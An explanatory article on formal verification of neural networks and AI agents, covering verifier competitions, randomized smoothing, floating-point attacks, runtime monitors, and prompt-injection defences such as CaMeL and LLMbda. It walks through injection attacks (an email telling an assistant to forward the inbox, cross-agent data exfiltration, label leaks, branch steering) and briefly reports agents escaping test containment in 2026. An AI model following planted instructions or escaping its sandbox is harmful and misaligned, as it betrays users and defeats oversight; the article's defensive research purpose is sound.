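Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Better algorithms and faster hardware contributed. Splitting remains essential, as SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that adjusts its linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

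The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all its properties. Those properties concern changes to particular photographs, and some allow only one pixel to change. Small changes leave most units in the same state, so the verifier has few cases to split.

The percentages also depend on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. The CIFAR-100 set omits images for which a basic version of the bounds already gives a proof, so a 64% success rate on it understates the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle. Almost all the image problems concern local robustness, which does not cover whether the network's answer is correct or most changes to real objects, such as snow on a sign.

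Version 2.0 of the standard format, released in 2026, makes more general properties easier to state. It can express a property of several networks at once, so a verifier can compare a network with a specification network. A verifier can also compare two runs of the same network, which is necessary for checking monotonicity. In a new set of 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a violation in every one.

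### Can users trust a verifier's answer?

Most of these tools report that a property holds without producing a proof that a separate program could check. Users must therefore trust the whole verifier, a large and heavily optimised program, whereas Lean users need to trust only a small kernel. A counterexample is easier to trust because anyone can run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require checkable proofs, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

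The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still had 94 answers counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples. For example, most of the 955 errors of another tool, Agate, seem to come from a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples.

Some problem sets have known answers, which makes them a better test. One contains 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

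The results on the vision transformers show why known answers matter. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may be unusually good at this kind of network, but its score is weak evidence of that until someone checks the proofs independently. The people who prepared the set had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200 unless another tool found one. On a different set with eight violated properties, ACT gave one valid counterexample and had seven answers counted as incorrect.

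The second-place tool, Vibecheck, is AI-written verification software. A small team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Such a program would once have taken two students and a professor years. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and had no answers counted as incorrect, which is a good record for a new tool but doesn't prove that it has no bugs.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

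Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, they compute bounds on the network's output for a whole neighbourhood of each training image and penalise the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. This tends to produce networks for which even simple bounds are fairly tight.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theorem that for any robust classifier, there is a similar network that interval arithmetic alone can prove robust, though that network may have to be exponentially large.

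In practice, certified networks are much less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can also prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these results for recent networks, where the distance is the largest allowed change to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Image set and distance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
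|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in only ten classes, such as cats and lorries. A network that tolerates changes of 8/255, which people would barely notice, misclassifies more than 40% of these pictures even without an attacker.

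At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, partly because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more images when checking the wide network, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The wide network may be just as robust. If α,β-CROWN had proved it robust on every image where time ran out, its certified accuracy would be about 75%.

### Randomised smoothing

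Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for networks too large for branch and bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer. The noise in each colour value is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

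Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely class, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up, B. Then g returns A for every image within a distance R of x:

```
R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))
```

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

```
R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64
```

The formula works because a small shift of the image only slightly changes which noisy copies f is likely to see. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance r. Even in the worst case,

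```
probability of A   ≥   Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)
probability of B   ≤   Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)
```

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The attacker can change the answer only once these two limits meet, and solving for r gives R. In the example, both limits reach 50% at a distance of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee is tight, so nobody can promise a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

The calculation treats f as a black box, so it works for any number and type of units. But nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the developer has to estimate it from samples, and the guarantee holds only with some chosen confidence. If f gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, then with 99.9% confidence pA is at least 0.99993, and R is about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A million copies would raise R only to about 2.2, so a much larger radius requires more noise.

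More noise makes the image harder to recognise, which reduces the method's accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% for a radius of 0.5 in 2019, when no other method could certify any useful ImageNet classifier. The result isn't directly comparable with the table above, because the radius here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a typical ImageNet input with 150,528 colour values, a radius of 0.5 would let an attacker change about 16,000 of them by one level out of 255, or a single value by half the full range.

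The guarantee also covers only g. Because g may have to run f thousands of times for each image, a company might certify g but ship f to save computing time. Its product would then have no guarantee.

Like other robustness guarantees, smoothing can certify a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this to measure how robust an attack is. It takes an image that fools the smoothed classifier and computes the radius within which every other image fools it in the same way. An attack with a large radius will still work if the image changes slightly on its way to the classifier.

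### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. Rounding can break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof of monotonicity based on the exact function would therefore not apply to the program.

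The order of operations can matter too. Numbers in the usual 32-bit format have 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,217 (which is 2^24 + 1) gets rounded to 16,777,216:

```
(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216  =  0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1  =  1
```

In exact arithmetic both results are 1. Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give different results on two machines.

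These errors are usually tiny, but attackers can look for cases where they matter. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that a verifier had declared safe but that the real network misclassified. They also built networks that made a verifier give wrong results.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so that their bounds are correct for the network in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that this still doesn't cover the network people run, which is also subject to rounding. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A unit that computed the sum above could act as the switch in such a network, outputting 1 for normal behaviour and 0 for hidden malicious behaviour.

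This matters most to anyone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. A developer who trained the network has little reason to fear a hidden switch and can leave a safety margin, for example by requiring the correct class to win by more than the largest plausible rounding error. Szász and colleagues say it is computationally much harder to prove what that error is for every possible order of operations.

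Another option is to verify the program that does the network's arithmetic, including the rounding. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could be right under the rules. The 2026 rules specify which software runs the network and allow no tolerance on the input. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

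### From small transformers to language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their main operation, attention, gives each position in a text a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the information from all positions using these weights. Softmax is a curve, so it can't be split into a few exactly linear cases as ReLU can. Attention also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

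For two positions with scores s and t, both between −1 and 1, the weight of the first position is

```
weight  =  e^s / (e^s + e^t)
```

Suppose a softmax weight is e^s / (e^s + e^t), where s and t each lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic divides the largest possible numerator, about 2.72, by the smallest possible denominator, about 0.74, and gives an upper bound of 3.7, even though a weight can never exceed 1. The true maximum is 0.88, at s = 1 and t = −1. Bounds as loose as 3.7 become useless after a few layers, so much recent work tries to tighten them. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), for example, optimises the softmax exactly instead of approximating it.

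The vision transformers in VNN-COMP show the current limits of such proofs. They have two or three layers, replace one standard operation with another that is easier to verify, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties undecided when pixel values could change by just 1/255. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

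Verifiers might be able to prove more about a network if they used information about how it works. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by training one-layer transformers to find the largest of K numbers and proving lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers, that takes about 17 million runs for K = 4 and would take more than 10^36 for K = 20.

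A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works, for example that attention gives more weight to larger numbers and the rest of the model copies whichever number gets the most weight. The proof can then check each of these steps separately, without listing every combination of K numbers. It must assume that anything the explanation doesn't account for causes the worst possible error. A poor explanation therefore lowers the minimum accuracy the proof can guarantee, but doesn't make the guarantee false.

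*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations of a network, because better explanations give shorter proofs with tighter limits. The method is seriously limited as a way to guarantee behaviour, because each part of a network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers, and they add up in a worst-case proof. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key obstacle even in their toy models, which lacked some standard parts of a transformer. They suggested settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would be easier to obtain but would no longer rule out an attack.

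*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes the more theoretical approach of relating transformers to simpler abstract machines whose abilities are already well understood. This could show what a given design can and cannot compute. The work is a research proposal and doesn't yet provide a guarantee for any language model in use.

For now, proofs about text mostly cover a small network attached to a large one. In the sentence classifiers from VNN-COMP, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes and found that 662 contained a point that the small network misclassifies.

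As with the guardrail classifiers, some of those points may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that turns sentences into points. Developers who need a guarantee about a product built on a language model must therefore get it from the conventional code around the model, such as a runtime monitor that checks each action before it takes effect.

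## What can be guaranteed about a system that contains a neural network?

Hybrid systems, such as coding agents and assistants that manage a user's email and calendar, join neural components to symbolic ones. Guo and colleagues expected such systems to spread, and described two directions of attack. An attacker can reach the model through the conventional software around it, most often by prompt injection, which hides instructions in data that the model reads. An attacker can also use the model against the software. For example, an agent might answer questions about a database by writing Python code. If an attacker gets the model to write code that bypasses the database's access rules, the Python interpreter will run it. An attacker might also get a customer-service chatbot to pay a refund that the company doesn't owe.

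In 2025 Guo and colleagues knew of no defence with a provable guarantee for hybrid systems, which combine neural and symbolic components. They recommended adapting older protections such as privilege isolation, which gives each component only the access it needs, and monitoring systems as they run. For the long term, they suggested dividing the proof into separate goals for the two kinds of component. Proofs about neural networks still cover only small models or narrow properties, so designers usually verify the code that limits the network's actions rather than the network itself.

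### A monitor that can take over the brakes

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², but take half a second to respond.

```
distance during the delay   =  20 × 0.5         =  10 m
distance while braking      =  20² / (2 × 5)    =  40 m
total                                           =  50 m
```

A small program called a runtime monitor reads the speed and the gap to the obstacle. The network drives while the gap is above 50 m. When the gap reaches 50 m, the monitor overrides the network and brakes.

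The proof uses an invariant, as the proof of the copy routine did. While the network is driving at speed v, the gap must be at least 0.5v + v²/10. Once the brakes respond, the car travels vt − 2.5t² metres in t seconds, and the distance it still needs to stop falls by the same amount. The gap therefore never becomes shorter than this stopping distance, so the car stops before the obstacle or, at worst, just as it touches it.

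A real monitor checks at intervals, so it must also allow for what the network could do before the next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the network can accelerate by 2 m/s², the car could be 2 m closer and slightly faster by the next check, so the monitor has to take over at 52.9 m.

This proof does not depend on the network's weights. The car stops in time even if the network is badly trained or an attacker controls its output completely.

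Control engineers have used this arrangement since the 1990s under the name Simplex architecture. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple, formally verified one stands by, and a switch selects which is in control. Shielding, a related method from reinforcement learning research, corrects individual actions. Developers compute in advance which actions are safe in each situation, and the shield replaces any other action the network outputs. With a gap of 52.5 m, a shield would stop the network from accelerating but let it hold its speed until the next check. Developers can also use a shield during training, so that a network can learn by trial and error without causing crashes.

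The proof assumes that the monitor reads the true distance. If the sensor reads 10% too high, the true gap is only 45.5 m when the monitor brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h. If the reading is known never to be more than 10% too high, the monitor can prevent this by braking at a reading of 55 m.

Nobody can give such a limit for a neural network that estimates the distance from camera images. It may be accurate on nearly every test image and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The monitor then gets no report of the lorry and doesn't brake, so the proof is of no use. Developers can instead calculate the distance from radar with conventional code, or use the shortest reading from several sensors. With several sensors, an attacker would have to fool all of them to cause a crash, but could stop the car by making any one of them report an obstacle that isn't there.

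### Checking an agent's tool calls

A monitor for a software agent has nothing to estimate, because a request to refund $80 contains the exact amount.

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, lets developers write rules for such requests. This rule would limit the refund chatbot:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"support",
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource
) when {
    resource.customer == context.customer &&
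    context.amount <= resource.total
};
```

The resource is an order, and the context is information the application supplies with each request. The agent may refund an order only to the customer who placed it, and only up to the order's total.

Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules, refuses every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. Amazon's engineers proved both properties in Lean for a model of Cedar. Customers run a separate Rust version, which the engineers test against the Lean model on many random inputs. A further tool translates the rules into logic so that a solver can determine, for example, whether a new set of rules permits anything that the old one refused. Amazon also offers Cedar on its AgentCore platform to control agents' tool calls. The check runs outside the agent's model, so a prompt injection cannot make the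 model skip it.

The developer still has to give Cedar the right information. If the model fills in the customer's name, an attacker can get it to fill in someone else's, so the name should come from the login system. Cedar also evaluates each request separately. Ten full refunds of the same order would all satisfy the rule above, unless the application subtracts earlier refunds from the total.

Every route to the tool must also pass through the monitor. Developers cannot assume this, because in several cases in 2026, agents under test escaped the environments meant to contain them.

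### An assistant that reads a hostile email

Many harmful requests look just like useful ones. An email assistant has to send messages to new addresses, and a rule that checks only the address can't separate those the user chose from those a stranger chose. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to language models receiving the user's request and the text of an email as one stream of tokens. No known method reliably makes a model follow only the user's request. He argues that training another model to detect injections isn't enough, because an attacker will look for the 1% that a 99% accurate detector misses.

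Willison's 2023 post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker wrote that email, gave their own address as Bob's, and included hidden instructions for the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the attacker.

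1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program:

```
mail    := get_last_email()
address := ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to: address, text: "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. Even if it follows the order to forward the inbox, it can only return a value, and the program has no step that forwards anything.
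4. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address as Bob's. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. The address is unknown, so the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

The fixed program prevents the forwarding, however persuasive the hidden text is. It would not stop the reminder from going to the attacker, which was a flaw in Willison's original design. The labels and the policy prevent that, unless the user approves the address without checking it.

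### How many attacks succeed, with and without CaMeL

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to teams of agents, in which an orchestrator divides each task among specialised agents. The researchers ran 949 attacked tasks for each entry in the table, using CaMeL's fixed programs but none of its policies. One of them had also worked on CaMeL.

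| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Version for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show any benefit from adding CaMeL. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed and published, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's guarantee also covers injections that nobody has tried yet.

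The attacks in the third column that got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's program correctly treated the database text as data, but then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as the user's instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

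Each agent had followed a program based only on what it trusted, yet the team as a whole was insecure. The version for teams sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful, mainly because the privileged model has to write the program before any data has been read. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, whereas CaMeL can only follow paths already in the program. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The version for teams lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.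 Sometimes an agent returned data for a different period from the one requested, and the program continued anyway.

Policies have a greater downside. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies, keeping the two models and the fixed program in both versions.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
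|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The percentages come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, so they are very uncertain. A similar system, TypeGuard, showed the same pattern on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where its policies reduced the number completed from 15 to 8 out of 21.

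The loss is partly unavoidable. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the file has to determine who gets the money, which a strict policy forbids. The assistant can ask the user to approve the payment, but people who see such requests all day tend to approve them without reading them. Willison also doubts that ordinary users can write and maintain good policies, since he finds it difficult himself after two decades in application security.

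### Leaks in the labels, and a proof that excludes them

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on its interpreter labelling every value correctly. The system has no formal proof of this, and Garby and colleagues found ways around the labels. One is a trick that researchers have known for decades. Suppose a policy forbids sending secret data to strangers, and the program is:

```
tmp  := true
rich := true
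if balance > 1,000,000:   tmp  := false
if tmp:                   rich := false
if rich:                  email the stranger "rich!"
```

If the balance is above a million, the first condition sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter labels `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL updates a label only when a line runs, so `rich` stays public and the interpreter allows the email. If the balance is lower, the program sets `rich` to false and sends nothing. Either way, the stranger learns whether the customer is a millionaire.

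They also found a leak outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether each attempt fails may reveal one bit of a secret. The retry loop has no labels, so an attacker who can influence it could extract the secret bit by bit.

Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents, with an interpreter written in Lean. They proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run. Because a language model's replies are partly random, non-interference here means that secrets don't change the probability of any result an outsider sees, except by affecting whether a run finishes. A corresponding guarantee limits how untrusted data can affect trusted actions. The proof covers the same Lean program that calls the model, so no separate, unproved copy is needed.

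This is an advance on 2025, when Guo and colleagues found no such proof. The proof still treats the language model as a source of arbitrary text and does not cover the model's judgement. The benchmark's tools were simulated inside LLMbda, so the theorem does not cover a real bank's software. Developers still have to label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.

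The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. This is partly because its model may write exceptions, called endorsements, that let chosen untrusted data through a check. The model must write them before it sees any outside data. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsements, the agent blocked this attack but also could not complete the task when the file was unaltered.

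### Accepting a plan only with a proof

LLMbda's theorem covers all programs at once. Another approach is to require a proof for each plan before the agent carries it out. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, uses the example of a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. In his design, the model has to write its plan in a simple logical language, and the company writes its business rules in the same language. For a car with a minimum price of $30,000, they might look like this:

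```
rule:   never agree to a sale below 30,000
plan:   if the customer offers at least 1, agree to the sale
```

A solver looks for a case that the plan allows and the rule forbids. An offer of $1 is such a case, so the system rejects the plan and has the model generate another. If the new plan allows a sale only at $30,000 or more, the solver finds no counterexample and the sale can go ahead.

The model can also supply a proof for an independent checker to verify, as in the generate-and-check loop for programs. Meijer argues that this suits agents well because a model can easily produce another plan if the checker rejects one.

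Checking the whole plan instead of single requests allows rules about how the steps fit together. For example, a rule can forbid any path by which keystrokes reach the internet. But the company has to write its rules in logic, and any mistake it doesn't write a rule against remains possible. In Meijer's design, a model also translates the user's request into a formal specification. If the model mistranslates the request, the agent may carry out a proved plan that the user didn't want. Meijer's talk gives examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how many everyday tasks an agent could complete under these restrictions.

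### Permitted actions can still be harmful

As long as their assumptions hold, all of these systems can guarantee that an agent takes no forbidden action, but they cannot guarantee that it chooses well among the permitted ones. For example, the quarantined model in CaMeL still reads the attacker's text, so an email can make it return a false summary. If the user only wants to read the summary, the program violates no policy.

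A permissive program gives the attacker more actions to choose from. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. With policies turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, although the program already contained every one of them.

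*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a similar attack, called branch steering, on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agent's program may include one branch for a normal page and another for a page that asks for confirmation. An attacker who draws a fake button can make the vision model report the wrong kind of page, which sends the program down a dangerous branch. As with the car's distance sensor, a proof about the program depends on a neural network's output. The paper also tests redundant checks of the screen as a defence, but these don't provide the same guarantee as the fixed program.

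Developers can reduce the danger by permitting each agent fewer actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses designs from researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent that only handles refunds is less useful than a general assistant, but its owner can calculate the most that a successful attack could cost. If the payment system limits refunds to $5,000 a day, an attacker who controls the model completely can steal no more than that each day through refunds.

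## Can the guarantees reach what an AI system does in the physical world?

A payment system can enforce a refund limit because a refund is an entry in its own records. But many of the harms people fear from advanced AI happen outside the computer. A DNA synthesiser can check each order against a list of banned sequences, but whether the finished molecule makes anyone ill depends on biology. Some researchers want to extend proof to such physical effects.

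### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest proposal, in *Provably safe systems*. They assume that some artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every task, will be hostile or in hostile hands. They would therefore have dangerous machines block any action that doesn't come with a proof of safety. In their example, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the plan would fail at every stage. Data centres would likewise run only programs that come with proofs.

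An AGI could write these proofs itself, because a proof checker would reject false ones. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs in use would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Developers would train a network to discover an algorithm, then have AI rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code with a proof. So far, researchers have built proofs from explanations of how a network works only for toy models.

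Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in everything the axioms could describe. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find. This is correct for a finite computer if the axioms describe it completely. If the axioms leave something out, the lack of a proof shows only that they don't rule out a violation, which may still be impossible in reality.

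### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the idea into a general design. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. The design has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically what the AI system's outputs would do to its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
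- The **verifier** checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

A specification for a network on its own can mention only inputs and outputs. With a world model, it can also mention consequences.

Suppose an AI system decides each minute how much water to pump into a 1,000-litre tank, up to 50 litres at a time. Customers draw between 10 and 30 litres a minute, and the gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres.

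```
world model:     next level = level + pumped − drawn
                 10 ≤ drawn ≤ 30
                 level ≤ reading + 2

specification:   next level ≤ 1,000

verifier:        approve only if  (reading + 2) + pumped − 10  ≤  1,000
```

If the gauge reads 960, the verifier approves at most 48 litres. The certificate is one line of arithmetic.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

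| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, some of them audited by experts | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics, or a property that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Formal rules for limited properties, or rules that use a neural network to recognise a concept | A complete account of everything people want |
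| Verifier (0–10) | No measurement, or informal tests | Automated searches for failures | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

They count only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can at least calculate how much of the range of possible cases it hasn't yet covered. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level elsewhere, so a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

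Their suggested applications range from translating C into Rust, which requires a model of both programming languages, to having an agent design interventions to stabilise the climate, which requires a model of the planet.

### What ARIA has funded

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The original goal was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system's decisions take effect only if they came with a certificate. ARIA planned to test it on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) lists nine teams working on safety-critical applications. One of ARIA's teams, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and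 built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA also funded 22 projects on the underlying theory.

In November 2025 ARIA changed the programme's direction, cancelling an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

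ARIA then replaced its planned second round of physical applications with work on cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk models openly available, and events had refuted this. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that an attacker runs without it. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

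By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A central red team will attack the systems the teams verify. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but ARIA's programme page describes no physical system that already runs under such a guarantee.

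ARIA gave timing as its main reason for the change, so this isn't evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. But the programme best placed to test them will now mostly test something else. Dalrymple also mentioned that feedback comes much faster in information technology, which is one practical reason why proofs about software are ahead of proofs about physical systems.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

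The most detailed critique is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of physics, chemistry or biology. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

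Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an agent that would verify that the risk from any DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

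Even a perfect simulator would need the body's initial state as input. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Dickson's other main objection is that the properties people care about are hard to define. A rule that a chatbot must never misinform anyone can't simply require true statements, because a genuine photograph posted out of context can mislead people. Whether it does depends on who sees it and what they already believe.

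He accepted that AI would help find proofs but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. The later xv6 project partly supports him, since its agents wrote more than a million lines of proof but were poor at choosing the concepts for the specification.

### Limits instead of predictions

Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that a guarantee requires a model that allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows much that can't. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, and it doesn't have to make precise predictions.

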